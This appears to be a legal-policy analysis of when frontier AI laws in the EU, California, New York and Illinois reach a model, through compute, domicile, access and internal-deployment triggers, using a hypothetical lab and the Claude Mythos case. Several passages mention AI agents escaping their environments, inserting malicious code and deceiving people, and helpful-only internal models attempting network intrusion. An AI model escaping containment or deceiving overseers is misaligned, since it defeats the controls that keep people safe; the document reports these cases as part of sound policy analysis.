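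Developers also find ways to get more out of each operation. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Meyers and colleagues say other developers adopted this design after the Chinese company DeepSeek's success with it. If M used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the same pre-training would take about 6 × 10^24 operations and fall below the EU's threshold. This might make M somewhat less capable, but it probably wouldn't make M ten times less dangerous.

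A fixed threshold can also become too low. As labs use more compute for training, the 10^25 line covers models far behind the most advanced ones. EU law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so that standard rises as they improve, but the number changes only if the Commission amends it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. Any update would require the Legislature to change the law.

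California relies on developers to count their own training compute. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the state has no register of covered developers and no independent verification. If Lab A counted only the learning part of its reinforcement learning, it could conclude in good faith that M was under the threshold, and the state would never receive a document that revealed the mistake. New York and Illinois make large developers file disclosure statements, and Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, but both rules help only once a company accepts that it is over the threshold. California's yearly review must at least consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

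### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds treat them as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, so the number doesn't have to measure danger accurately. Tests and expert judgement can then guide the choice of precautions. On this view, catching a few harmless models doesn't matter much, as long as there is a way to exempt them and to add dangerous models the filter missed.

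Under EU law, a provider can argue that its model should not count as having systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It could designate the student if the student proved as capable as the most advanced models. The systemic-risk duties would begin when the Commission informed the provider, and the provider could ask for a reassessment after six months.

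This handles distillation and efficiency gains well, but it loses the main advantage of a compute threshold. Someone first has to notice what the model can do, usually when people are already using it. The Commission would therefore usually react to the student after its release, whereas it would have heard about M before training began.

California has no comparable power to designate models. The state's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that it might then need to pass another law. Until it does, the rules on frontier models don't cover the student, however capable it is.

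Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as another simple threshold, because it is easier to measure, harder to manipulate and doesn't depend on how developers build their models. It would work for a chatbot with 50 million customers. But M has no outside users if Lab A keeps it to itself, and no model has any before release. For the risks of M, counting users would therefore be worse than counting operations. More convincingly, they expect the compute line to matter less as the EU's AI Office gains experience, since few companies make such models and officials could examine each one individually.

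### Which government?

A compute threshold determines which models are large enough to regulate, but not which government may regulate them. Suppose a lab in Seoul trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, the same number as M. Both models exceed every threshold in this section, but that doesn't settle whether officials in Brussels, Albany or Sacramento have authority over either lab. If compute alone were enough, every government with a threshold could claim authority over every large model in the world.

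A compute rule therefore needs a second trigger that connects the model to a territory. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's has no express territorial limit, but Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume state law doesn't apply outside California.

In the EU, the second trigger is placing the model on the market, which is why Article 55 did not apply in the Munich example. This condition also limits the duty to notify early, because the Commission can expect to hear about M before training starts only if Lab A intends to put M on the EU market. If Lab A had no such plan and kept M out of use in Europe, it could train M with a hundred times the threshold compute without having to notify the Commission.

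## What if the law follows the developer's home?

Lab A can keep M out of Europe but would find it much harder to keep M out of California, where it has its head office. Under a domicile trigger, that head office is enough for California law to apply to M, even if M has no customers and nobody outside the company has ever seen its output.

### What a home government can do

Suppose officials in Brussels and Sacramento both suspect Lab A of hiding a bad test result. If Lab A sells M in Europe, the European Commission can demand documents and impose fines, and the Dublin office gives it some leverage. But the engineers, test logs and chips are in California, where European officials have no right to enter buildings. American authorities can search them under a warrant, summon an engineer to testify under oath, freeze a bank account or ask a court to halt a training run. A foreign government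 has to ask the Americans to do these things.

Home governments routinely use such powers in other risky industries. Kwon and Casper point out that America's nuclear regulator has inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols before and during testing. AI labs face nothing similar. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request a model's code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper read the bill as enforceable only after a company has released the system to outsiders, which would give up much of the home government's advantage.

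California's SB 53 doesn't use the stronger powers either. It gives the state no right to inspect a lab or stop a training run, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation, an amount Lab A earns in under five hours.

A law that applies where the developer is based can better protect the developer's staff. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, a frontier developer may not punish employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. If Lab A fires such an employee, a court can intervene before the case is decided. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the firing, Lab A must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. A court in Paris could do little for an engineer in San Francisco. But the protection is narrow.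 An engineer who notices something alarming while training M may not count as responsible for safety risks, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's frontier law has no whistleblower protections.

### How three states tie a lab to their territory

California, New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds, but their territorial wording differs. California defines a frontier developer only by what it trains, so the law, read literally, covers a lab in Seoul as fully as Lab A. Any requirement that the developer have a link to California has to come from the courts' presumption that state law does not apply outside the state.

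The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its final text, applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New ...". "Developed" is a domicile trigger, and a few engineers fine-tuning M in a Manhattan office would probably satisfy it. "Deployed" is an access trigger, since the Act defines it as making a model available to a third party. "Operating" seems to cover M running in a data centre in Buffalo, even if all its users are elsewhere. If Lab A trains M in California and uses it only there, the Act doesn't apply, however dangerous M is.

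The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed mentions development in only one provision, which forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. The other duties, such as incident reports and the annual audit, apply to developers, whom the act defines without mentioning location. A court would probably add a territorial limit, as in California.

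| What a large lab does | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a frontier model in the state and sells it nowhere | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Trains it in Seoul and sells subscriptions in the state | Probably applies | Applies | Filing duty applies; the rest probably does |
| Trains it in Seoul, with no staff, machines or customers in the state | Probably does not apply | Does not apply | No filing duty; the rest probably does not apply |

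New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, which works as a form of registration. Each developer must list its names, its main address and any New York offices, its significant owners, and three contacts for officials. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change, and pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. Officials will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Kwon and Casper note that registration reveals who the developers are but not what systems they run internally.

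The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.02% of Lab A's revenue. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to "transmit" a required document, if a court agrees that the disclosure statement counts as one.

### Moving away

Training runs are the easiest thing for a lab to move, because engineers can control chips from anywhere, but moving them does little to avoid California's law. If Lab A rents a data centre in Texas to train M's successor, it is still the company that trained the model, and it still makes its decisions in California. Reincorporating in another state would help even less.

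Lab A would have a better chance of avoiding the law by using a foreign subsidiary. California's frontier law defines a frontier developer as the "person" who trains the model, so if a Singapore subsidiary trained M's successor, Lab A could argue that the subsidiary was the developer. The subsidiary would count as a large developer because the revenue test includes affiliates, but it would have no presence in California. This argument would be harder to make in New York and Illinois, which define a person to include a group "acting in concert". California's frontier law has no such definition, but a court could still find that Lab A trained the model if Lab A's staff ran the project from California.

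Few labs are likely to relocate to escape a domicile rule at present. Moving researchers and their families is harder than moving paperwork, and publishing a risk plan costs far less than relocating. Labs would have a much stronger reason to leave a state that could halt a training run. An access trigger is harder to escape by moving, because a company can't take its customers with it. A lab that left California to escape a domicile rule could still sell to Californians, while a lab that wants to escape the EU's rules on models has to give up the European market.

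### Governments that would rather not

A home government may also have the power to regulate but choose not to, because it collects the taxes and wants its own companies to win. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax". European leaders also worry about acting alone. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises *New York Times* reporting that the Commission had yet to decide whether to regulate more, given the possible harmful economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries did not follow.

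American states are home governments with another government above them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the situation at the end of November 2026. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the FTC can cancel state laws.

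Pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling, though. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

Congress could settle the matter, since a federal statute overrides conflicting state law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year block on state laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main things the California, New York and Illinois laws require. The word "new" might spare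 laws already passed, depending on the final text. Under the bill, states could still regulate companies and people who *use* AI, but they would lose power over the labs in their territory.

In November Trahan proposed a softer version, called floor preemption, which would keep stricter state laws and override weaker ones. A federal deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident would replace California's 15-day deadline, but Illinois's audit requirement could stay unless Congress passed one at least as strict. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the odds for this version. Although California fears federal preemption, its own SB 53 overrides any local rules from 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

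### Pigs and models

Even where Congress has passed no law, courts read the US Constitution's commerce clause as forbidding states to discriminate against businesses from other states or to burden trade between states too heavily. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers live in pens too small to turn around in. Most of the farms were in other states, so the producers argued that California was in effect regulating farming elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled against them, rejecting the idea that large effects outside a state make its law almost automatically invalid.

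The decision helps a state that sets conditions on models sold to its residents, since selling a model in Los Angeles is much like selling pork there. It helps less if California demands a risk plan from a Texas lab for a model that no Californian can use. The Court distinguished the pork law from laws that directly regulate out-of-state dealings by people with no connection to the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's territorial clause could protect its law against this kind of challenge, and notes that California's law has no equivalent. Lab A would have a weak case against California because its head office is there.

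### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that frontier AI laws cover developers based on characteristics of the whole business, such as annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do, and that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves across all its work, including with models it hasn't released.

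Lab A might fine-tune M every week, run several versions at once and have them call on one another. A rule about models would require its lawyers to decide which versions are new models and which are only updates. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems as so entangled that it is hard to say where one ends. A rule about Lab A as a company avoids that question. It also suits a domicile trigger, because a model, unlike a company, may not have an address.

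The most serious objection is that a small company can have a dangerous model. Training the distilled student in the previous section might cost only about $5 million. A spending threshold high enough to spare ordinary start-ups would also spare a 40-person firm that trained this student on M's answers. Defenders can reply that dangerous abilities usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, so the authorities would have some warning. That reply is reasonable only if small firms need years, rather than months, to catch up. Even with a warning, the law would place no duty on the small firm unless officials could also designate individual models, as the European Commission can.

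### Export control

Governments have long controlled exports, and those controls are starting to cover AI. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The controls would apply if a lab in Hangzhou installed a restricted model on a bank's servers in Jakarta, but not if the bank's staff used the same model through a browser.

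The EU's output trigger applies wherever the software runs, as long as its outputs are used in the EU. China's draft is close to the reverse, because it would control the software's export regardless of where the outputs are used. This suits risks that arise once model weights leave the country, because a government can act before they do. The control is weaker for models that anyone can download, because the draft exempts technology that is already public and would put open-source exports through simplified licensing.

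Export control does nothing about harmful answers sent over the internet, or about a lab that uses its strongest model at home to build the next one. It is also partly meant to protect the exporting country. China's commerce ministry listed preventing misuse as one aim, but a government deciding whether to allow a model to be exported to Jakarta will think first about its own security and companies.

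### Harm in one country, labs in another

If M attacked a hospital in Tampere, Finland would suffer the harm, but California would have the developer's head office, the tax revenue and the power to search the building. Finland and Norway are leading an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk, 20 other countries have signed it and the EU backs it, despite American opposition to international regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, pointed to cases in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. She argued that well-designed rules build the trust that innovation depends on.

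A shared arrangement would also weaken the excuse that regulating first only helps a country's rivals. But a monitoring body could enter Lab A's offices only if American authorities let it in, so the countries with the labs most need to join. For now, Finnish officials could not even count on seeing the report that Lab A must send to California after a critical safety incident, because SB 53 lets the state share such reports with its own legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments.

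## Can a developer avoid a rule by withholding access?

Lab A would probably lose some of its staff if it moved out of California. Avoiding the EU's rules on models is easier because they have an access trigger. Lab A only has to refuse European customers and block connections from Europe, and it can then sell M everywhere else without taking on the EU's duties for systemic-risk models.

### What counts as access

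A developer meets the EU's access trigger by placing a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Article 3(10) of the EU AI Act defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so giving one company in Munich a free trial could be enough.

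Bird & Bird lists the examples that the European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give of how a model can reach the market. Lab A might offer M through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions to M on Lab A's computers. It might also offer M through a web page or a cloud service, ship a physical copy, install M in a customer's own infrastructure, or post the weights for download. The list also includes some uses inside a company's own business. The Commission states in the guidelines that they are not legally binding but will guide enforcement.

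Lab A can't avoid the rule by building M into another product. If it sells a tax assistant containing M in France, it has also placed M on the market under Recital 97, even if it never offers M directly. Bird & Bird point out that the guidelines quote this recital without explaining its limits, so it is unclear whether the recital applies if the tax assistant uses M for only one question in a thousand.

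The same kind of work can meet the access trigger but not the output trigger, or the reverse. If a translator in Lyon uses M for a client in Toronto, Lab A has supplied M in the EU, even though the translation goes to Canada. If a translator in Toronto uses M for a client in Lyon, the translation goes to the EU, but nobody there has access to M.

A lab can predict who will have access to its model more easily than where the outputs will be used, because the lab decides who gets a login. Lab A can therefore deliberately avoid being covered by a law in Europe by withholding access there. It has to do so from the start, because placing on the market means first supply. If Lab A sells M in Europe for a month and then withdraws it, it has still placed M on the market.

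### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided against a public release. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, and was the only model to have finished the attack.

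Anthropic gave the preview to a small group so that they could fix their software first. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) describes the group as mainly American, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. The European Commission tried for weeks to get access, and had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May without success. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing a comparable model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, with European authorities and businesses.

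The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on models. In *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, LaCasse reports on a European Parliament committee hearing held on 6 May. Anthropic had declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the committee that from 2 August Anthropic would be subject to her office's jurisdiction in order to operate in the EU. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, went further and said that once the new powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

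The AI Act's duties apply to each model separately. If Lab A sells an older model, L, in Europe but keeps a newer one, M, out, it must meet the duties for L as its provider, but M is not necessarily covered. The Commission can question Lab A about L, and it might argue that it needs information about M to check the answers. It is much less certain that the Commission could insist on testing M.

Anthropic had also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how providers can meet the Act's duties on models. CMS says signatories must finish a full assessment of systemic risks two weeks before placing a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Some commitments apply earlier. For example, Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, quotes a measure under which signatories should proceed with developing or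 using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable.

Pistillo warns that a provider's duties before releasing a model the Act covers are separate from the question of whether the Act covers the model at all. The Code explains how to comply with the Act and can't extend it to other models, so Anthropic's signature alone could not have brought Mythos under the Act in April. Sioli accordingly expressed only a hope that, if Anthropic released Mythos to the general public, it would have taken every precaution to keep its commitments. A European release would strengthen the Commission's position by letting it ask how Anthropic had assessed the model's risks during development.

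Anthropic was not entirely free to choose, either. Schaefer reported that Washington had opposed wider access on security grounds. In June the Commission warned that American restrictions should not discriminate (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Later that month Anthropic was cleared to restore a newer model, Mythos 5, to some American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*, 2026).

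ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, finally got access to Mythos 5 in September and began testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so its tests help Europe's defences more than they help the AI Office supervise the model.

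The Act doesn't specify whether lending a model to an EU agency for testing, as in ENISA's case, counts as supply in the course of a commercial activity. If it does count, a lab that helps European officials would bring its model under the Act, and its lawyers might advise it not to help. The Commission therefore has good reason to read the definition narrowly here.

### Attacks from outside the EU

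CMS says it is unclear whether the AI Act would cover a model that its developer blocks in the EU if someone used it to hack software there. Suppose Lab A blocks M throughout Europe, but a criminal in Singapore buys a login to M and uses it to break into a hospital's network in Lyon.

On the access reading, the Act's rules on models do not apply, because Lab A has not supplied M to anyone in the EU. This is true however badly the hospital is harmed.

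The output reading is more promising for the hospital, because M's commands run on the hospital's computers and the Commission has counted an agent's actions as output when explaining the transparency rules. A court could find that the criminal had used M's output in the EU, which would bring Lab A within scope as a provider. But Lab A would have only the same light duties as in the Munich example, and it could cite the Commission's exception to the transparency duties for unauthorised use. The criminal would also have duties as the deployer, but he has already broken more serious laws.

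| What happens | Access trigger | Output trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A New York bank uses M to check software that it runs only in New York | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The bank sends M's findings to its engineers in Frankfurt, who use them to fix software there | Does not apply | Applies, with light duties |
| A criminal in Singapore uses M to attack a hospital in Lyon | Does not apply | May apply, with light duties |
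| Lab A gives the bank's Frankfurt engineers their own logins | Applies, with Article 55 duties | Applies if they use the findings in the EU, but adds little |

Lab A might also rely on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. CMS thinks Anthropic could probably have used this exclusion for Mythos. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS doubts that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's name for the limited release, counted as such testing.

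CMS is probably right that Glasswing was not real-world testing. Article 3(57) defines that as temporary testing that gathers data on whether a system meets the Act's requirements, and Anthropic's partners had a different aim. JPMorganChase, for example, used Mythos to find flaws in its own software because the model was good at finding them. That aim also makes it hard to call Glasswing a test of Mythos at all. The exclusion would fit better if Anthropic had hired outside experts to look for faults in Mythos.

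While Lab A keeps M out of Europe, it hardly needs the exclusion, because the access trigger does not apply. The exclusion would matter if Lab A gave M to a few European partners and called this a test. If a court accepted that description, Lab A could have European users without having to meet the duties on models.

The Commission has since taken a broader view of tests that go wrong. In October an official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its testing environment and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). At least one lawyer disputes this. Applying the official's argument to a customer who uses a model as a weapon would extend it beyond escapes.

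### The Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on models in four main ways:

- It can demand documents and information. Under the rules described by Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, it can fine a company just for refusing.
- It can evaluate a model, and CMS notes that it can fine a provider that does not make the model available for this. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* allows the AI Office to have independent experts do the work.
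- It can request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* includes steps to comply with the Act, steps to reduce a systemic risk after an evaluation has raised serious concern, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The AI Office may first start a structured dialogue with the provider.
- It can fine a provider. For a company as large as Lab A the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as for the transparency duties, which comes to $60 million.

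The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen said officials wanted to know how labs stop people, or AI, from stealing their models, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Officials also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how labs monitor use after release. By October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents.

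A small staff has to exercise these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, who would have plenty to do even if every lab cooperated.

Restricting a model is the most drastic power on the list, but it does little about a model that was never available in Europe. Suppose the Commission learns of the attack on the Lyon hospital and asks Lab A to restrict M in Europe. Lab A has already done this, so the criminal keeps his login and other European hospitals are no safer.

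A request to reduce the risk would help more. Lab A could watch for customers who probe hospital networks and end their access. Since Lab A runs M on its own computers, that safeguard would protect hospitals in both Lyon and Toronto. But the Commission can require it only if the Act's rules on models cover M, which means that Lab A must have placed M on the EU market. The EU may therefore have more influence over a dangerous model if European companies can buy access to it.

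Fines have a similar limit. The 3% is a share of worldwide turnover, so a lab can't shrink the fine by selling little in Europe. But a lab can only be fined for breaking a duty, and Lab A has no Article 55 duties for M.

The older model, L, gives the Commission some indirect influence over M. If L has systemic risk, Lab A must secure it under Article 55. Lab A probably keeps M on the same network and under the same protections, so better security for L would help protect M, but it would not limit what customers use M for.

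The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. According to CMS, the Commission could apparently designate Mythos without evaluating it, but CMS doubts that this would be productive. Designation increases the duties a provider already has, and a lab that has placed no model on the market has none.

### Caution or evasion?

Developers have a good safety reason to give a dangerous model to a few users first. Fewer accounts mean fewer chances for a thief or a careless employee to misuse it, and software makers can fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. Some of the benefit also reaches people outside the group. When Apple fixes a flaw in its operating system, phones in Madrid get the fix too.

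A developer can also have good reasons for its choice of testers. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted the best outside testers while limiting leaks and bureaucracy. He called the EU AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said the UK's AI Security Institute had a proven track record.

Against this, attackers can choose targets outside the group with access. Apple's repairs don't protect software that only a European bank runs. Paul Timmers, a professor at KU Leuven and former Commission official, worried that Mythos could quickly expose flaws in the ageing software of closely connected banks, and that failures could spread from one to another. Leading American banks already had access. CMS mentions fears that open-weight models could match Mythos within six months. If that forecast was right, European defenders had little time to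 prepare. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 only five months after Anthropic announced the preview.

Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were already fixing their software successfully with less sophisticated models, and that frontier AI was not a doomsday for security. That makes the delay less alarming, but it doesn't help a bank whose software has flaws that only the stronger model can find.

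Nothing in these accounts shows that Anthropic left Europe out to escape the AI Act. It had signed the Code, it was talking to the Commission, and its own government opposed wider access. But the legal result would have been the same if it had wanted to avoid the Act, because the access trigger does not depend on a lab's reasons.

A lab that wanted to avoid the Act could probably afford to wait. Suppose Europe brings in a quarter of Lab A's revenue, or $500 million a year, and withholding M drives away a tenth of that business. A six-month delay would cost about $25 million. Over several years the loss would grow as rivals sold Europeans better models, so most commercial labs would eventually want to enter the market. But during the first six months, defenders know least about what the model can do, and the EU's duties on models might not yet apply.

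A developer can limit a model's release and still give Europe's defenders access. OpenAI held back its own cyber model from the public but offered it to European authorities. It had commercial reasons to look more helpful than Anthropic, but the officials who test a model benefit whatever the motive. Lab A could likewise let European officials and hospitals look for flaws with M while refusing ordinary customers. As long as Lab A keeps M off the EU market, this access would be voluntary, and the lab could withdraw it at any time.

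## Is a model that never leaves the lab covered?

Instead of only keeping M out of Europe, Lab A could offer it to nobody outside the company. Its staff would still use M every day to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. Having no customers would remove the most obvious ways for the EU AI Act to apply.

Some labs may soon choose to keep models in the lab. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

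### What is different inside a lab

Labs use their models before they release them, so the most capable model is often one that outsiders can't try. Internal versions also tend to have fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which labs train to comply with any request because refusals hinder research.

Internal models can also have much wider permissions than public ones. They may read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. The public version of a model will normally refuse if a customer asks it for a way into a company's network. If an engineer asks a helpful-only version the same thing, it may make a serious attempt, and it already has a login to the lab's servers. Even if the engineer is only testing the lab's defences, a careless instruction could do real damage.

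Some risks are lower inside a lab, because the users are known employees and the company controls the computers. But each of those few thousand employees has much more power than the many anonymous users the model would have if it were released. Kwon and Casper add that internal models eventually affect the public, because they shape what the lab releases next and how soon.

### Four routes into the EU Act

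The EU AI Act doesn't expressly mention internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarizes a longer memorandum by Pistillo, who works at Apollo. It says internal models are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act, but Pistillo finds four ways Article 2 might apply to them, each with a weakness.

A model used only inside a lab could be covered if the lab puts a system that runs on it into service, which includes supplying the system for the provider's "own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Suppose Lab A gives its Dublin engineers a coding assistant that runs on model M. Lab A built the assistant for its staff, so their use of it is the intended purpose, and the Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish employees from customers. But Article 2(1)(a) covers general-purpose models only when they are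 placed on the market, while it also covers systems that are put into service. The Act might therefore apply to the assistant but not to M, which is the dangerous part. It is also unclear how courts would read "in the Union". A San Francisco engineer who opens the assistant in a Paris hotel room has used it in the EU, but few people would say that Lab A had put it into service there.

Pistillo's second route is a broad reading of "placing on the market", which would cover models directly. It relies on the words "commercial activity" in the Act's definition. EU guidance on product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business. On that reading, Lab A places M on the market when it gives M to its Dublin staff to help them work faster. The European Commission's guidelines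 on general-purpose models, as Freshfields also notes, list some internal uses among their examples of placing on the market.

This stretches ordinary language, because a baker who gives his staff a loaf for lunch has not put it on the market. Pistillo himself has doubts, since this reading would make "placing on the market" and "putting into service" mean almost the same thing. The Commission's example is also narrower than it looks. According to *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, internal use counts only if the model is essential to a product or service or affects individuals' rights.

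A third possibility is to treat Lab A as a deployer located in the EU. This is hard to dispute if its Dublin office uses the assistant, wherever Lab A built it, because the Act sets no limit on the kind of professional use. But Lab A would then have few duties beyond AI literacy, since a coding assistant is not on the high-risk list and Article 55 applies only to providers.

The last route is the output trigger. In Pistillo's example, a foreign lab runs a research system abroad and shares the results with its EU staff, who use them there. If M works out a faster training method in California and the Dublin team uses it, Article 2(1)(c) applies to Lab A. If only the San Francisco staff use the method, the trigger does not apply, although M is just as capable and dangerous. Even when the trigger applies, it covers systems and imposes only the light duties from the Munich example.

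### Recital 97 on both sides

The duties that address M's risks therefore depend on whether M counts as placed on the market when it is only a component of an in-house assistant. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act supports arguments on both sides.

Lab A's opponents would point to the AI Act's integration rule. When a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", and the duties on models apply. Pistillo finds this the most persuasive argument for covering internal models, because model weights can do very little until a lab adds tools and permissions, which turns the model into a system. For instance, Google DeepMind built its coding agent AlphaEvolve around its Gemini models and used it to improve its data centres, chip designs and the training of Gemini itself. On this view, almost every internal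 use that matters would trigger the duties on models.

Lab A would point to the next sentence, which exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. The firm Weil treats it as the main point and answers "Generally, no" to the question of whether the Act applies to a model used only internally.

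The exemption is narrower than it first appears because both conditions must hold. If Lab A uses M to fix faults in L, the older model it sells in Europe, M may be essential to a service. If it uses M to analyse the private behaviour of L's users, which Kwon and Casper give as a typical internal use, it affects those people's rights. Lab A has a stronger claim to the exemption if it uses M only to tidy the company's meeting notes.

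Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the recital continues with a sentence that helps the Commission, which is that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of their potentially serious effects. Read in order, the recital sets out a rule, an exemption, and an exception to that exemption for the most dangerous models. M is at eleven times the EU's compute threshold, so Lab A could not use the exemption for it.

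Lab A's lawyers would reply that the "relevant" obligations are only those that already apply, and that a recital cannot extend an article that covers models only once they are on the market. Pistillo answers that the Act would then, oddly, apply to a simple in-house tool for sorting job applications but not to the lab's most capable model. The Commission seems to have the better reading of the recital, while Lab A has the better reading of Article 2. No court has yet decided between them.

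Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume the models they keep in-house fall outside regulation. She starts from OpenAI's finding that a model meant only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. She thinks the question of whether regulation covers internal models is especially important for AI systems that build their own successors, because labs often do that work internally.

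Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) argues that the same definitions leave a structural gap. The drafters had a finished, released model in mind, it says, but labs keep improving existing models, and an unreleased model can already act on its own and cause harm. This is compatible with Andrš's warning that companies should not rely on being outside the Act, since the commentary is warning regulators not to rely on the Act covering those companies.

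### How cheaply Lab A can stay outside

Lab A can avoid most of this argument by deciding which of its staff may use M, and for what:

| How Lab A uses M | Output trigger | Article 55 duties for M |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin engineers log in to an assistant that runs on M | Applies | Disputed, because of Recital 97 |
| Dublin engineers have no login but work with code that M wrote in California | Applies, with light duties | Probably do not apply |
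| San Francisco staff use M to keep L running for European customers | Arguable | Arguable, because M may be essential to a service |
| San Francisco staff use M only to build its successor | Does not apply | Do not apply |

Moving from the top row to the bottom one would cost Lab A very little. Suppose 50 engineers in Dublin would use M, each costs Lab A $300,000 a year, and M makes them 10% more productive than L does. If Lab A gives them L instead, it loses work worth about $1.5 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of its revenue and a fortieth of the $60 million maximum fine. An administrator could make the change in an afternoon by removing the Dublin office from a list of permitted users.

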